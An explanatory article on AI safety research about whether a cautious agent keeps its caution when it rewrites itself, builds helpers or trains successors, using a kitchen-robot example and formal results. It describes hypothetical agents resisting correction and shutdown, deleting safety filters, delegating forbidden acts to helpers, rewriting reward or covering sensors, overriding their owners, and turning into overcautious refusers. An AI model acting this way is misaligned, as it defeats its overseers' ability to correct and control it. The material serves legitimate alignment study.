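# Whether a cautious AI agent stays cautious when it modifies itself, delegates or builds successors

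## What it means for caution to survive

Some designs for AI agents include caution, a tendency to avoid acts that might be forbidden or harmful, even when that means doing the task less well. A cautious agent might ask before it acts, limit its side effects or accept shutdown. AI safety researchers study whether this caution lasts when the agent rewrites its own code, hands work to other systems or trains its replacement.

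Suppose a household robot's owner tells it to clean the kitchen and avoid damage. The robot moves slowly around the glassware and asks before it touches anything unfamiliar. Halfway through, it builds a small helper from spare parts to finish the job. The owner's instruction did not mention helpers. The robot may have copied its caution into the helper, left it out because a careless helper works faster, or tried to copy it and failed. The forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* works through a similar case, in which a robot on a grid builds a second robot that is not bound by the first robot's penalty for side effects.

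### Agents, utility and the systems that agents build

The formal work takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, takes an action and receives an observation from its environment. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks utility that arrives later, so the utilities u₁, u₂, u₃, … add up to u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … With γ at 0.95, a clean kitchen worth 1 now is worth about 0.77 if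 it comes five steps later. A robot that delays the cleaning by five steps to ask a question therefore loses about 0.23, even if nothing would have broken without the question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can build a careful helper, which finishes the kitchen with probability 0.90 and breaks nothing, or a fast one, which finishes with probability 0.99 but breaks a dish with probability 0.20. A finished kitchen adds 1 to the robot's utility. If any broken dish subtracts 1, the careful helper scores 0.90 and the fast one 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, so the robot builds the careful one. If only a dish that the robot itself breaks subtracts 1, the fast helper scores 0.99, so the robot builds that one instead. The robot could handle dishes the same way under either utility function, so the owner could not tell which one it has by watching it clean.

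Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), memory or decision rule. Everitt and colleagues represent it by splitting every action into something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy that will govern its next step. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead. An agent that doesn't modify itself keeps choosing its current policy or utility function. Their definition includes some odd cases, such as a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, but it excludes ordinary learning. A standard learning algorithm responds differently to the same situation as it gains experience, but it follows a single policy throughout, because a policy in their sense takes the whole history as input.

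Self-modification is harder to define for agents that run on language models. Such an agent can revise the files that persist between tasks, including its memory, its reusable skills and the controller files that steer it, without changing the model's weights. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, treats such revisions as a way for local interactions to become lasting changes in behaviour, so it makes sense to count a rewritten memory as self-modification too.

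A subagent is a separate system that an agent builds or instructs to do part of its work while the agent keeps running. A successor takes over the agent's role. The kitchen helper is a subagent. If the robot copied its software into a better body and switched itself off, the new machine would be a successor. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) groups both, along with whatever they build in turn, as "secondary agents". The difference matters for supervision because a robot that is still running can watch its helper and stop it. It matters less for design, since an agent deciding what its replacement should be like faces much the same problem as one deciding what code it should run tomorrow.

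### Reflective stability and reflective consistency

A trait that lasts through such choices is usually called reflectively stable, a term from *Reflective stability* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent is reflectively stable "in some regard" if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard. Because stability applies to a particular trait rather than to the whole agent, an agent could keep its goal through every rewrite but lose its caution in the first one.

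Yudkowsky's example of a stable trait is the goal of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that always takes whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If someone offers it a modification that would make it care about staples, it judges the offer by the same standard. It rejects the modification because a future version that cared about staples would make fewer paperclips.

Reflective consistency is a weaker condition. A trait is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it approves of successors that share it, though the agent may approve of others too. Yudkowsky's example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. It would approve of another satisficer but might also approve of a maximiser. Some traits fail even this test. On the usual analysis, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts only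 by what they cause, would switch to a different rule if it could rewrite itself.

In the kitchen example, the owner can expect a careful helper if the robot's caution is reflectively stable. If its caution is only consistent, the robot would accept building a careful helper but might also accept building a careless one. Its choice then depends on something other than its caution, perhaps on which design takes fewer resources to build or which it finds first in its search.

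A stable trait need not be a good one, as the paperclip maximiser shows. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a system that improves itself can probably fix its own weakness at poker or its poor grasp of general relativity as its general ability grows. It will not fix a preference for paperclips, because it does not see that preference as a flaw. The entry applies the same reasoning to priors, the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule will by default want copies of itself to have the same prior, or that prior updated on what it has seen. Caution that rests on a prior might therefore persist, but so might a badly set version that is too timid to be useful or overlooks some class of harm.

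A comment on the Arbital entry suggests avoiding this by building a system that defers to human judgement, so that it adopts whatever settings people would endorse after reflection instead of keeping its interim ones. The reply is that the system's model of human judgement could have the same flaw, working well in training but failing on an unusual case once the system had become powerful. Neither side persuaded the other. The dispute matters because designers want caution that the agent will not discard but that people can still adjust if they find they set it wrongly, and these aims are in tension.

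### Three ways to lose caution

A robot may end up with a careless helper because it had a reason to build one, because it could not tell that the helper was careless, or because some process of change gradually removed the caution without anyone choosing that.

When an agent has a reason to drop caution, it is usually that caution slows the work or rules out profitable actions. If the agent's own ranking does not penalize a successor's recklessness, the careless design ranks higher, as the fast helper did at 0.99 against 0.90. This can happen without any malfunction. A more intelligent robot with the same utility function would make the same choice, and might find a faster and more reckless helper to build.

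An agent that prefers a careful successor may still fail to get one. The entry *preference stability* on the forum LessWrong points out that less advanced agents might not understand which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. Such an agent would take an improvement that preserved its preferences if it knew of one, but none of the options it understands would do so. More intelligence does not obviously help if the successor is smarter still. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper on self-improving agents, explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in abstract terms. The robot, for instance, can confirm that the helper's program contains a rule about glassware, but it cannot work through everything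 a cleverer helper might do with that rule.

In early work on "tiling", the study of when agents maintain their properties over time, agents had to prove that their actions would meet some criterion. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025), this approach met serious obstacles in Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can show that its own proofs are sound. Demski instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility.

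Taken literally, Yudkowsky's definition also covers mistakes, since an agent that accidentally builds a careless successor has still built one. The paperclip argument shows only that the agent would not want to change its goal, not that it can recognise which changes would alter that goal.

An agent can become less cautious without having a motive to or making any decision about caution. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys related findings, including one about agents that learn from stored experience. Memories of harmless tasks that an agent had carried out made it more inclined to act unsafely. Memories of refusals made it less inclined to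 do so, but also made it turn down legitimate requests. In the web-agent test of the refusal effect, the model's weights stayed fixed and only the memories varied.

How much of this decline in safety comes from the process of change is still disputed. *SEABench* objects that earlier work finds lower overall safety in evolved agents than in unevolved ones but does not trace particular failures to particular updates, so chance or an unrelated factor could explain part of the difference. Even so, a single test is not enough to establish that an agent will stay safe. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an audit usually examines the current policy, while long-run safety depends on the learner that produces later policies. An agent can edit itself in ways that preserve its current competence but make it harder to correct later.

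The three are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs and rest on different evidence. A better utility function would remove the robot's motive for building a careless helper, but it would not help a robot that already prefers a careful helper but cannot recognise one. The arguments about motives and foresight mostly concern idealised agents, whereas researchers have observed erosion in working systems, over fairly short runs of updates. Pu and colleagues regard it as an open question what happens to behavioural requirements when a language-model system revises its own improvement procedure and reuses it over longer sequences.

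### Loss and justified relaxation

An agent can ask less often without becoming less cautious. Suppose the robot asks about every bowl, and the owner answers that the plastic ones can go anywhere. From then on, the robot puts the plastic bowls away without asking. A helper that inherits this knowledge and does the same has the robot's disposition, but starts out knowing more than the robot did.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a formal example. Their pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls towards 0 as the agent learns,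 while the value of its policy comes to at least match the mentor's. The agent applies the same worst-case rule throughout, so counting its requests for help would wrongly suggest that its caution had disappeared. On their assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause the unprecedented events its designers worry about.

People can also change the requirement. The owner might decide that a few chipped plates are acceptable if the clean-up is quick. Pu and colleagues allow for people to make authorised changes like this, but not for a system to redefine success on its own. They cite an experiment in which an evaluator and an agent's skills developed together. When the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, its report-generation measure passed almost every case.

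The hardest cases arise when an agent draws too broad a lesson from true evidence. Pu and colleagues describe an attack called OEP, which uses experiences that are correct in their own setting but do not justify the general rules an agent extracts from them. A robot that hears its owner's words about the plastic bowls and programs its helper to treat every bowl that way has lost some caution, even though it could cite those words in its defence. A reasonable test is whether an agent with the original disposition, given the same evidence and permissions, would have relaxed its caution as much. Applying this test requires a record of what the agent learned and who permitted what. The test should also detect excessive caution, since a helper that refuses to touch any dish has not preserved the robot's caution either. Pu and colleagues count both unjustified refusals and harmful acts as failures.

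### The kinds of caution

Designers have built caution into different parts of an agent. Worst-case reasoning, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, changes how the agent handles its own uncertainty. An impact penalty changes the reward by subtracting a term that grows with how much the agent changes the world or its own power. Limited optimisation changes how the agent chooses. A satisficer settles for any option above its threshold, and a quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Deference to people is called corrigibility, the willingness to let those responsible for a system correct it, modify it or shut it down. The usual definition of corrigibility also covers the systems an agent builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five requirements that Soares and colleagues published in 2015, including "corrigible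 progeny", which means that any new agent a corrigible agent creates must be corrigible too. Hudson explains that a corrigible agent is of little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that is not corrigible.

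## When an agent's goals protect its caution

Caution can be part of an agent's utility function or separate from it, as a rule that blocks certain acts or a trained habit of asking first. According to an old argument, a goal-directed agent protects its goals, which suggests that caution is safest in the utility function. Later work made this argument precise and identified several cases where it fails.

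### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A faster algorithm improves everything a system does afterwards, so a system with goals has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that slightly alters its goals has equally lasting effects, and could make everything that follows worse by the system's present goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist agent gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw this change would refuse it because it would judge the change by its present goals, as the paperclip maximiser does when it refuses to care about staples.

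Omohundro assumes an agent that chooses actions for their likely results and can model the effects of changing itself. He also assumes that advanced systems will come close to economic rationality. He defends this with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. A system that inspected its own design would remove such flaws if the repair didn't take too many resources. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

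Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a machine stores its utility function physically. A utility function could refer to its own stored value and reward the agent for changing it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it too, and reveal this to its opponents so that they believe its threats. Omohundro thinks the memory case is unlikely, but it could affect caution, since an agent might expect never to use a penalty for a very rare disaster and delete it.

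Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* extends the reasoning to successors. An agent with almost any goal serves that goal by building only agents with similar utility functions, provided it understands how its code relates to consequences in the world.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals as a means to achieving them. It argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it holds, because it no longer holds that one. This seems right about what rationality requires. The argument is weaker for an agent that ranks today's actions by their total future utility, because that agent considers the utility it would lose before it changes its goals. Formal work on goal preservation studies agents of this kind.

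### Three ways to value a modified future

Everitt and colleagues asked which agents the argument covers. In their model, an agent ranks actions by the total utility it expects, discounting later utility by a factor γ. Once the agent can change itself, that total is ambiguous. The agent might score later events with either its present utility function or the one it will have by then, and it might predict its later actions from either its present policy or the one it is about to install. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two choices.

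| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that predicts later actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it, to make high scores easy |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes, and resists changes by others |

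Everitt and colleagues' running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent evaluates the future using the new function, so the command gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the utility function in this way is optimal for any hedonistic agent. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving reward, and people might find it hard to stop.

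The ignorant agent predicts that it will go on playing as before, whatever it does to itself. It therefore sees no reason to make or avoid a change to its utility function, and may harm itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would lose games if its utility function gave every move a score of 1. It does not use the command, because it judges those losses by its present utility function.

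If the robots were penalized for breakages instead of rewarded for chess, the hedonistic robot would erase the penalty because its future self would then lose nothing by breaking things. The ignorant robot might overwrite the penalty while tidying its memory. Only the realistic robot would have a reason to keep it.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by that function, whatever the agent observes. To prove this, suppose a candidate policy would do worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing the candidate would lower its expected total utility, and an optimal policy will not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may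 still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its program. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which does not rule out other optimal policies that make harmful changes.

Everitt and colleagues assume the agent knows what each self-modification will do. They also assume its beliefs and utility function ignore the modification itself, so the agent gains or loses only through what happens afterwards. Their guarantee covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might act badly in situations that should never arise. The guarantee also doesn't cover tampering with the inputs to the utility function. The realistic chess player, which will not rewrite its goal, might still rewrite the chessboard program to report wins.

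Many learning systems fall outside these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free learners, which learn what actions lead to reward without predicting future scenarios, do not evaluate the future with their current utility function. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of actions, do not predict how a self-modification will affect their later policy. A system that learns its utility function from data might learn one that favors self-modification.

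Perfect optimisation matters more than perfect knowledge. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the agent can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) of future value, where γ is the discount factor. The loss is capped at 1/(1 − γ), the total value available. With γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 0.12 at step 50, 1.6 at step 100 and the full 20 by about step 150.

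The loss grows because discounting shrinks distant damage. A loss of 1.6 about a hundred steps from now counts as 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a rewrite that causes it. An agent that optimises perfectly but has an error of 0.01 in its utility function loses at most 0.4 in this example, and that limit does not grow with time. These are worst cases in a model where nobody can correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do this badly. Caution still looks especially vulnerable to harmful rewrites, because its benefits tend to come late, while the time it takes is lost immediately.

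### Where the caution is stored

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a careful route worth 6 or a fast route worth 10, but the fast route has a side effect that the designers forbid. Building a helper or rewriting a rule uses time or materials worth 1. The agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense and optimises well. Its choice then depends on how the designers stored the prohibition.

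| Option | Veto on the agent's own acts | Habit outside the utility function | Penalty of 100, whoever causes the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the careful route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the fast route itself | Forbidden | Blocked by the habit | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Build a helper that takes the fast route | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 − 100 = −91 |
| Rewrite the rule, then take the fast route | Forbidden | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 − 100 = −91 |

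If the utility function contains the veto, the agent will not delete it, because its present utility function forbids future violations by the agent itself. The theorem therefore holds in this case. But the veto does not cover the actions of the helper, which is a separate machine, so the agent builds the helper for a utility of 9 instead of taking the careful route for 6. Only the utility lost in building the helper could prevent this, and that loss would have to exceed 4.

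A habit outside the utility function is weaker still. Suppose a filter removes the fast route from the agent's list of options, but the utility function still values that route at 10. The agent then gains 3 by deleting the filter. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes this kind of failure as alignment properties that "uninstall themselves". Everitt and colleagues give the example of random exploration, a real design choice. Engineers often make a learning agent try random actions occasionally so that it does not get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. These actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

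Omohundro anticipated both workarounds. He considered giving a system a "revulsion" to changing its own code and concluded that the system would treat the revulsion as another obstacle. It might build proxy agents to run the computations it could not run itself, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that layer instead. His conclusion assumes that the revulsion stays separate from the system's goals, as the habit does in the example.

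The penalty of 100 puts every fast option below the careful route, because the agent's current utility function counts the side effect even when a helper or the agent's rewritten future self causes it. Any penalty over 4 would be enough if the side effect were certain, and the larger figure provides a margin when it is not. If the agent believes that its helper has only a 2 per cent chance of causing the side effect, the expected penalty is 2 and the helper scores 7, so the agent builds it. The agent is still as cautious as before, but whether a 2 per cent risk is tolerable depends on what the designers meant by "forbidden".

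The wording of the penalty matters too. If it applies only when a camera records the side effect, the agent can cover the camera, which subtracts 1, and take the fast route for a total of 9. Omohundro makes the same point about a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. He recommends stating the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. That is hard to do in Everitt and colleagues' model, where utility depends on the agent's actions and observations, and the observations may be wrong.

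### "I must not do it" and "it must not happen"

Moral philosophers have terms for the difference between the veto and the penalty. An agent-relative constraint refers to the person who follows it, as in "I must not lie." An agent-neutral aim gives everyone the same target, such as a world with fewer lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) warns that philosophers have drawn this distinction in three main ways that do not agree, but the rough version is enough for the example. Consequentialism judges acts by their results. Deontology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the term, covers theories about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, class simple consequentialism as agent-neutral and deontology as agent-relative.

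In the standard test case, someone could kill one person to prevent five other killings. An agent-neutral aim of minimising killings would permit this. Deontologists usually wouldn't, and Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, a repost from a philosopher's blog, gives their usual reason, which is that each agent has a special responsibility for its own actions. The veto in the example and the impact penalties that later sections call indexical have the same structure. They make the agent responsible for its own side effects but not for anyone else's.

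People who hold such constraints don't normally hire someone else to do what they refuse to do. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, quoted in Philosophy News, holds that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want others to do so either. The blog illustrates the opposite attitude with a bystander at a footbridge, where pushing one person into the path of a runaway trolley would save several. The bystander thinks it wrong to push anyone himself but shouts "Push!" at a stranger. An agent with only a veto on its own acts does something worse, because it builds a machine to do what it refuses to do itself.

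*Deontological Ethics*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, describes three ways of defending deontology against such cases, two of which bear on delegation. One holds that doing harm differs morally from allowing it, at least in some contexts. The other is Thomas Nagel's idea that some moral reasons apply only to particular people. Neither defence was meant to excuse delegation. Someone who builds a machine knowing that it will cause harm has done more than allow the harm, and a designer could define "my acts" to include harm caused this way. But an AI system depends on that definition being written down, whereas a person usually has other reasons to care what happens to the victim.

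### Caution that interferes with people

An agent-neutral penalty stops the agent from delegating harm, but it also gives the agent a reason to control other people. Suppose the owner is about to take the fast route and will certainly cause the side effect. If the agent takes its careful route and leaves the owner alone, it scores 6 − 100 = −94. If it also locks the owner out, it loses 1 point for doing so and scores 5. It would lock the owner out even if the chance of the side effect were only 2 per cent, because the expected penalty of 2 points is more than the 1 point it loses. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to cause one side effect to prevent two.

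The same penalty can make the agent hard to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specified the utility function wrongly and want to change it. Suppose they decide that the side effect is harmless and propose to delete the penalty. The agent expects its edited self to take the fast route, which scores −90 under its present utility function. That expectation keeps it from deleting the penalty itself, and it would also sacrifice some utility to stop the designers from doing so.

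One reply is to penalize only side effects caused by the agent or by anything it builds or instructs. The helper still scores −91. The agent is no longer penalized for the owner's accident, so leaving the owner alone scores 6 and locking the door scores 5. This seems the most promising version, but its safety depends on how "cause" is defined. An agent could leave a dangerous tool where the owner will probably pick it up, or persuade the owner that the fast route is a good idea. A definition that misses these cases recreates the problem of the bystander at the footbridge, while one that counts every distant influence gives the agent a motive to supervise everybody again.

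Designers could instead keep the broad penalty and add a second penalty of 100 for overriding a person. Locking out the owner then scores 6 − 1 − 100 = −95, slightly worse than −94, so the agent doesn't intervene. But if the owner is about to cause two side effects, leaving the owner alone scores −194, and the agent locks the door. The designers could cap the total penalty for accidents caused by people at 100, so that intervening always scores worse. The agent would then treat ten accidents as no worse than one, and would not act to stop a catastrophe it could easily prevent.

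Philosophy News suggests a more principled form of this reply. On its account, a constraint can be agent-neutral without telling anyone to minimise violations. Everyone should prefer that people respect the constraint, even when breaking it would prevent several other violations. A utility function could express this by ranking a history in which the agent overrides its owner below one in which the owner has an accident. Everitt and colleagues' utility functions can do this because they score the whole history of actions and observations, not just the final state. Somebody still has to specify which interventions count as overriding a person and which as help, and a warning shouted across the kitchen might be either.

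### How far the stability result reaches

These arguments rest on a more general claim, that any agent that maximises expected utility is stable when it modifies itself or creates successors. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, calls this "almost a theorem" and lists the conditions it depends on. Other agents must care only about the agent's decisions, not its internal structure. The agent must face no social pressure to become something different, and its limited memory and computing power must not affect its motivations. It must also have no difficulty trusting its own future reasoning, which is where the proof-based approaches ran into trouble. Finally, it must have no stake in acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between agents that cannot communicate.

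Several of these conditions could easily fail for a cautious agent. Customers might pay more for a system whose code visibly lacks a penalty that hinders its work, or a rival might threaten the agent to exploit its restraint. In either case, the agent could gain, as judged by its current values, from changing those values, much as in Omohundro's example of revenge.

A reader's comment on the post notes that an agent may accept a self-modification with a high expected utility despite some risk that it will change the agent's preferences. In the example, suppose an upgrade raises the value of the careful route from 6 to 9 but has a 2 per cent chance of erasing the penalty, after which the agent would take the fast route, worth −90 by its current preferences. The upgrade's expected utility is 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 90 = 7.02, which is more than 6, so the agent accepts it. After twenty upgrades with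 the same independent risk, the chance that the penalty has gone is about one in three. An agent that looked further ahead would count the damage from all its later jobs and so accept less risk, but it would still accept some.

Armstrong considers the result somewhat stronger in the opposite direction, where an agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to become one that does. The pressure comes from the kind of exploitation Omohundro described, which *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by Bales, summarises as a series of trades that guarantees the agent a loss. Its strength depends on the agent's circumstances, ranging from none for an agent that makes a single decision to a great deal for one that makes trillions of related decisions. Armstrong describes an agent that escapes the pressure by keeping a record of its past choices and departing from its preferences only when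 following them would make it lose something and gain nothing. Limited memory would make this hard to sustain.

An agent whose preferences do not fit the expected-utility pattern may lose its caution as it changes into a stable agent. Armstrong reports that an agent that approximately maximises one utility function might end up exactly maximising a different one. A designer who builds caution out of such preferences therefore has to ask which stable agent would result and whether it would still be cautious.

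## Caution that comes from not knowing what is forbidden

Designers who cannot list every forbidden act may try to make an agent cautious by making it unsure. One such agent asks people what they want because it does not fully know its own goal. Another, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, plans for the worst hypothesis about the world that it still considers plausible. Neither agent needs a penalty for specific side effects, but both can come to prefer a less cautious successor, for different reasons.

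### Why an unsure agent asks

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without consulting the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know how much the action is worth to her.

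Suppose the kitchen robot is considering throwing out a chipped vase. It assigns probability 0.6 to the owner wanting the vase gone, which would make throwing it out worth +10, and probability 0.4 to her treasuring it, which would make throwing it out worth −10. Throwing the vase out without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks, a rational owner allows the act only when it is good for her, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, a gain of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to the standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who can choose how to use it.

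The proof holds only if the human's choice depends on what the act is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, a shutdown would give the robot no information about that worth. Waiting would then lead to acting or switching off at random, so its expected value could not exceed that of the better option.

The robot can use the same calculation to evaluate a successor. Suppose one candidate is certain that the owner wants the vase gone. It sees no benefit in asking her, and if it had the slightest doubt about her judgement, it would act without her. The current robot uses its own probabilities, so it values this candidate at 2 and a copy of itself at 6, and rejects the overconfident design.

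The agent would also reject a successor that was too unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the average value of a robot that receives a noisy hint about the human's preference, and find that it is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty gives the robot more incentive to ask but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They advise human designers to consider this, but a robot designing its own replacement would face the same comparison.

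### When asking stops paying

Questions take time. If the delay from each one lowers the robot's payoff by more than 4, asking is worth less than 2, and the robot does better by throwing the vase out. It would then also prefer a successor that does not ask. Its goal and its uncertainty have not changed, but it had asked only because the answer was worth more than the delay.

The owner can also be wrong. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the vase is worth to her. If the robot gives probability p to the act being good, it gains 10 × (1 − p − e) by asking instead of acting, ignoring any penalty for asking. So it asks only if her chance of error is smaller than its own, which is 1 − p. At p = 0.6 it accepts an error rate of up to 40 per cent from her, but at p = 0.95 only 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where this is sensible, a self-driving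 car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. A successor that is more confident than its predecessor, or that thinks less of human judgement, therefore has less reason to ask a human, and it will often be right both to be more confident and to think less of human judgement.

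An AI agent may also be confident because of a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which programmer errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module instead of an entire prior and reward function. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, also questions the original result, because an AI agent might not value learning, and one that does might still not learn what people actually prefer.

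### Fully updated deference

The robot might be able to find out about the vase without asking its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information may do better to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a belief that the human's interventions are rational enough to be informative.

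Suppose the owner answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, so that asking her is worth 5.5, and that studying her old photographs would settle the matter for certain but lower the payoff by 0.2. Studying the photographs is worth 5.8, so the robot studies them. It is then certain about the vase, and any chance that she answers wrongly is a reason not to ask her. For a vase, this is the justified relaxation of caution described earlier.

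*Problem of fully updated deference* applies the same reasoning to the agent's whole goal. An AI that is uncertain about its true goal does better by learning that goal from observing people, then pursuing it directly, than by accepting shutdown. This undermines the hope designers might have that the AI will accept shutdown because people know something about the goal that it does not. If the AI can foresee that it will learn enough, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. By its own standards, a successor that has finished learning and does not defer is an improvement.

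That would be fine if the agent ended up learning the right goal, but it may not. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents what it describes as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and might sincerely ask, but no answer would stop it making paperclips, because it has no doubt about that part of its goal.

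*Problem of fully updated deference* goes through several repairs and finds each one self-defeating:

- The designers could make the AI believe that it cannot learn more about its goal from people. But then it has little reason to think that people would pursue that goal better than it would.
- They could make it regard human behaviour as ambiguous between several goals. If what people do is fairly good by all of those goals, though, the AI can probably find something that is better by all of them.
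- They could make the uncertainty impossible to resolve. The AI would then average over the remaining goals and treat the average as fixed. Unsure whether paperclips or staples matter, it might fill half the universe with each, which would probably score higher than anything people would do.

Changing the rule by which the AI learns its goal does not solve the problem either. An AI that expects its present rule to lead to one goal will resist a new rule that leads to another, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists a change to its utility function. It seems necessary for the AI to expect its own reasoning to be wrong even after accounting for that expectation. The article compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever city you choose will be the fatal one. The article leaves the problem open.

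The loss of deference would not matter if designers knew a learning rule that reliably led to the right goal, because they could then let the AI improve itself at any speed. As of 2017, according to the article, every formal proposal for such a rule had failed immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that knew its owner's preferences exactly might still not know some fact about the world that she knows. Even a fully updated agent would then have a reason to listen to her, though that reason is weaker the more its successor knows.

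### Planning for the worst model

The pessimistic agent considers its most probable models, taking as many as it needs to cover a set share of its belief, which Cohen and Hutter call β. Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 70, 27 and 3 per cent, and β is 0.95. It keeps the first two. One policy would earn 0.9 under the 70 per cent model and 0.2 under the 27 per cent model, while another would earn 0.6 and 0.5. An ordinary agent would choose the first policy, which has the higher average. The pessimist compares the policies' worst results, 0.2 and 0.5, and chooses the second.

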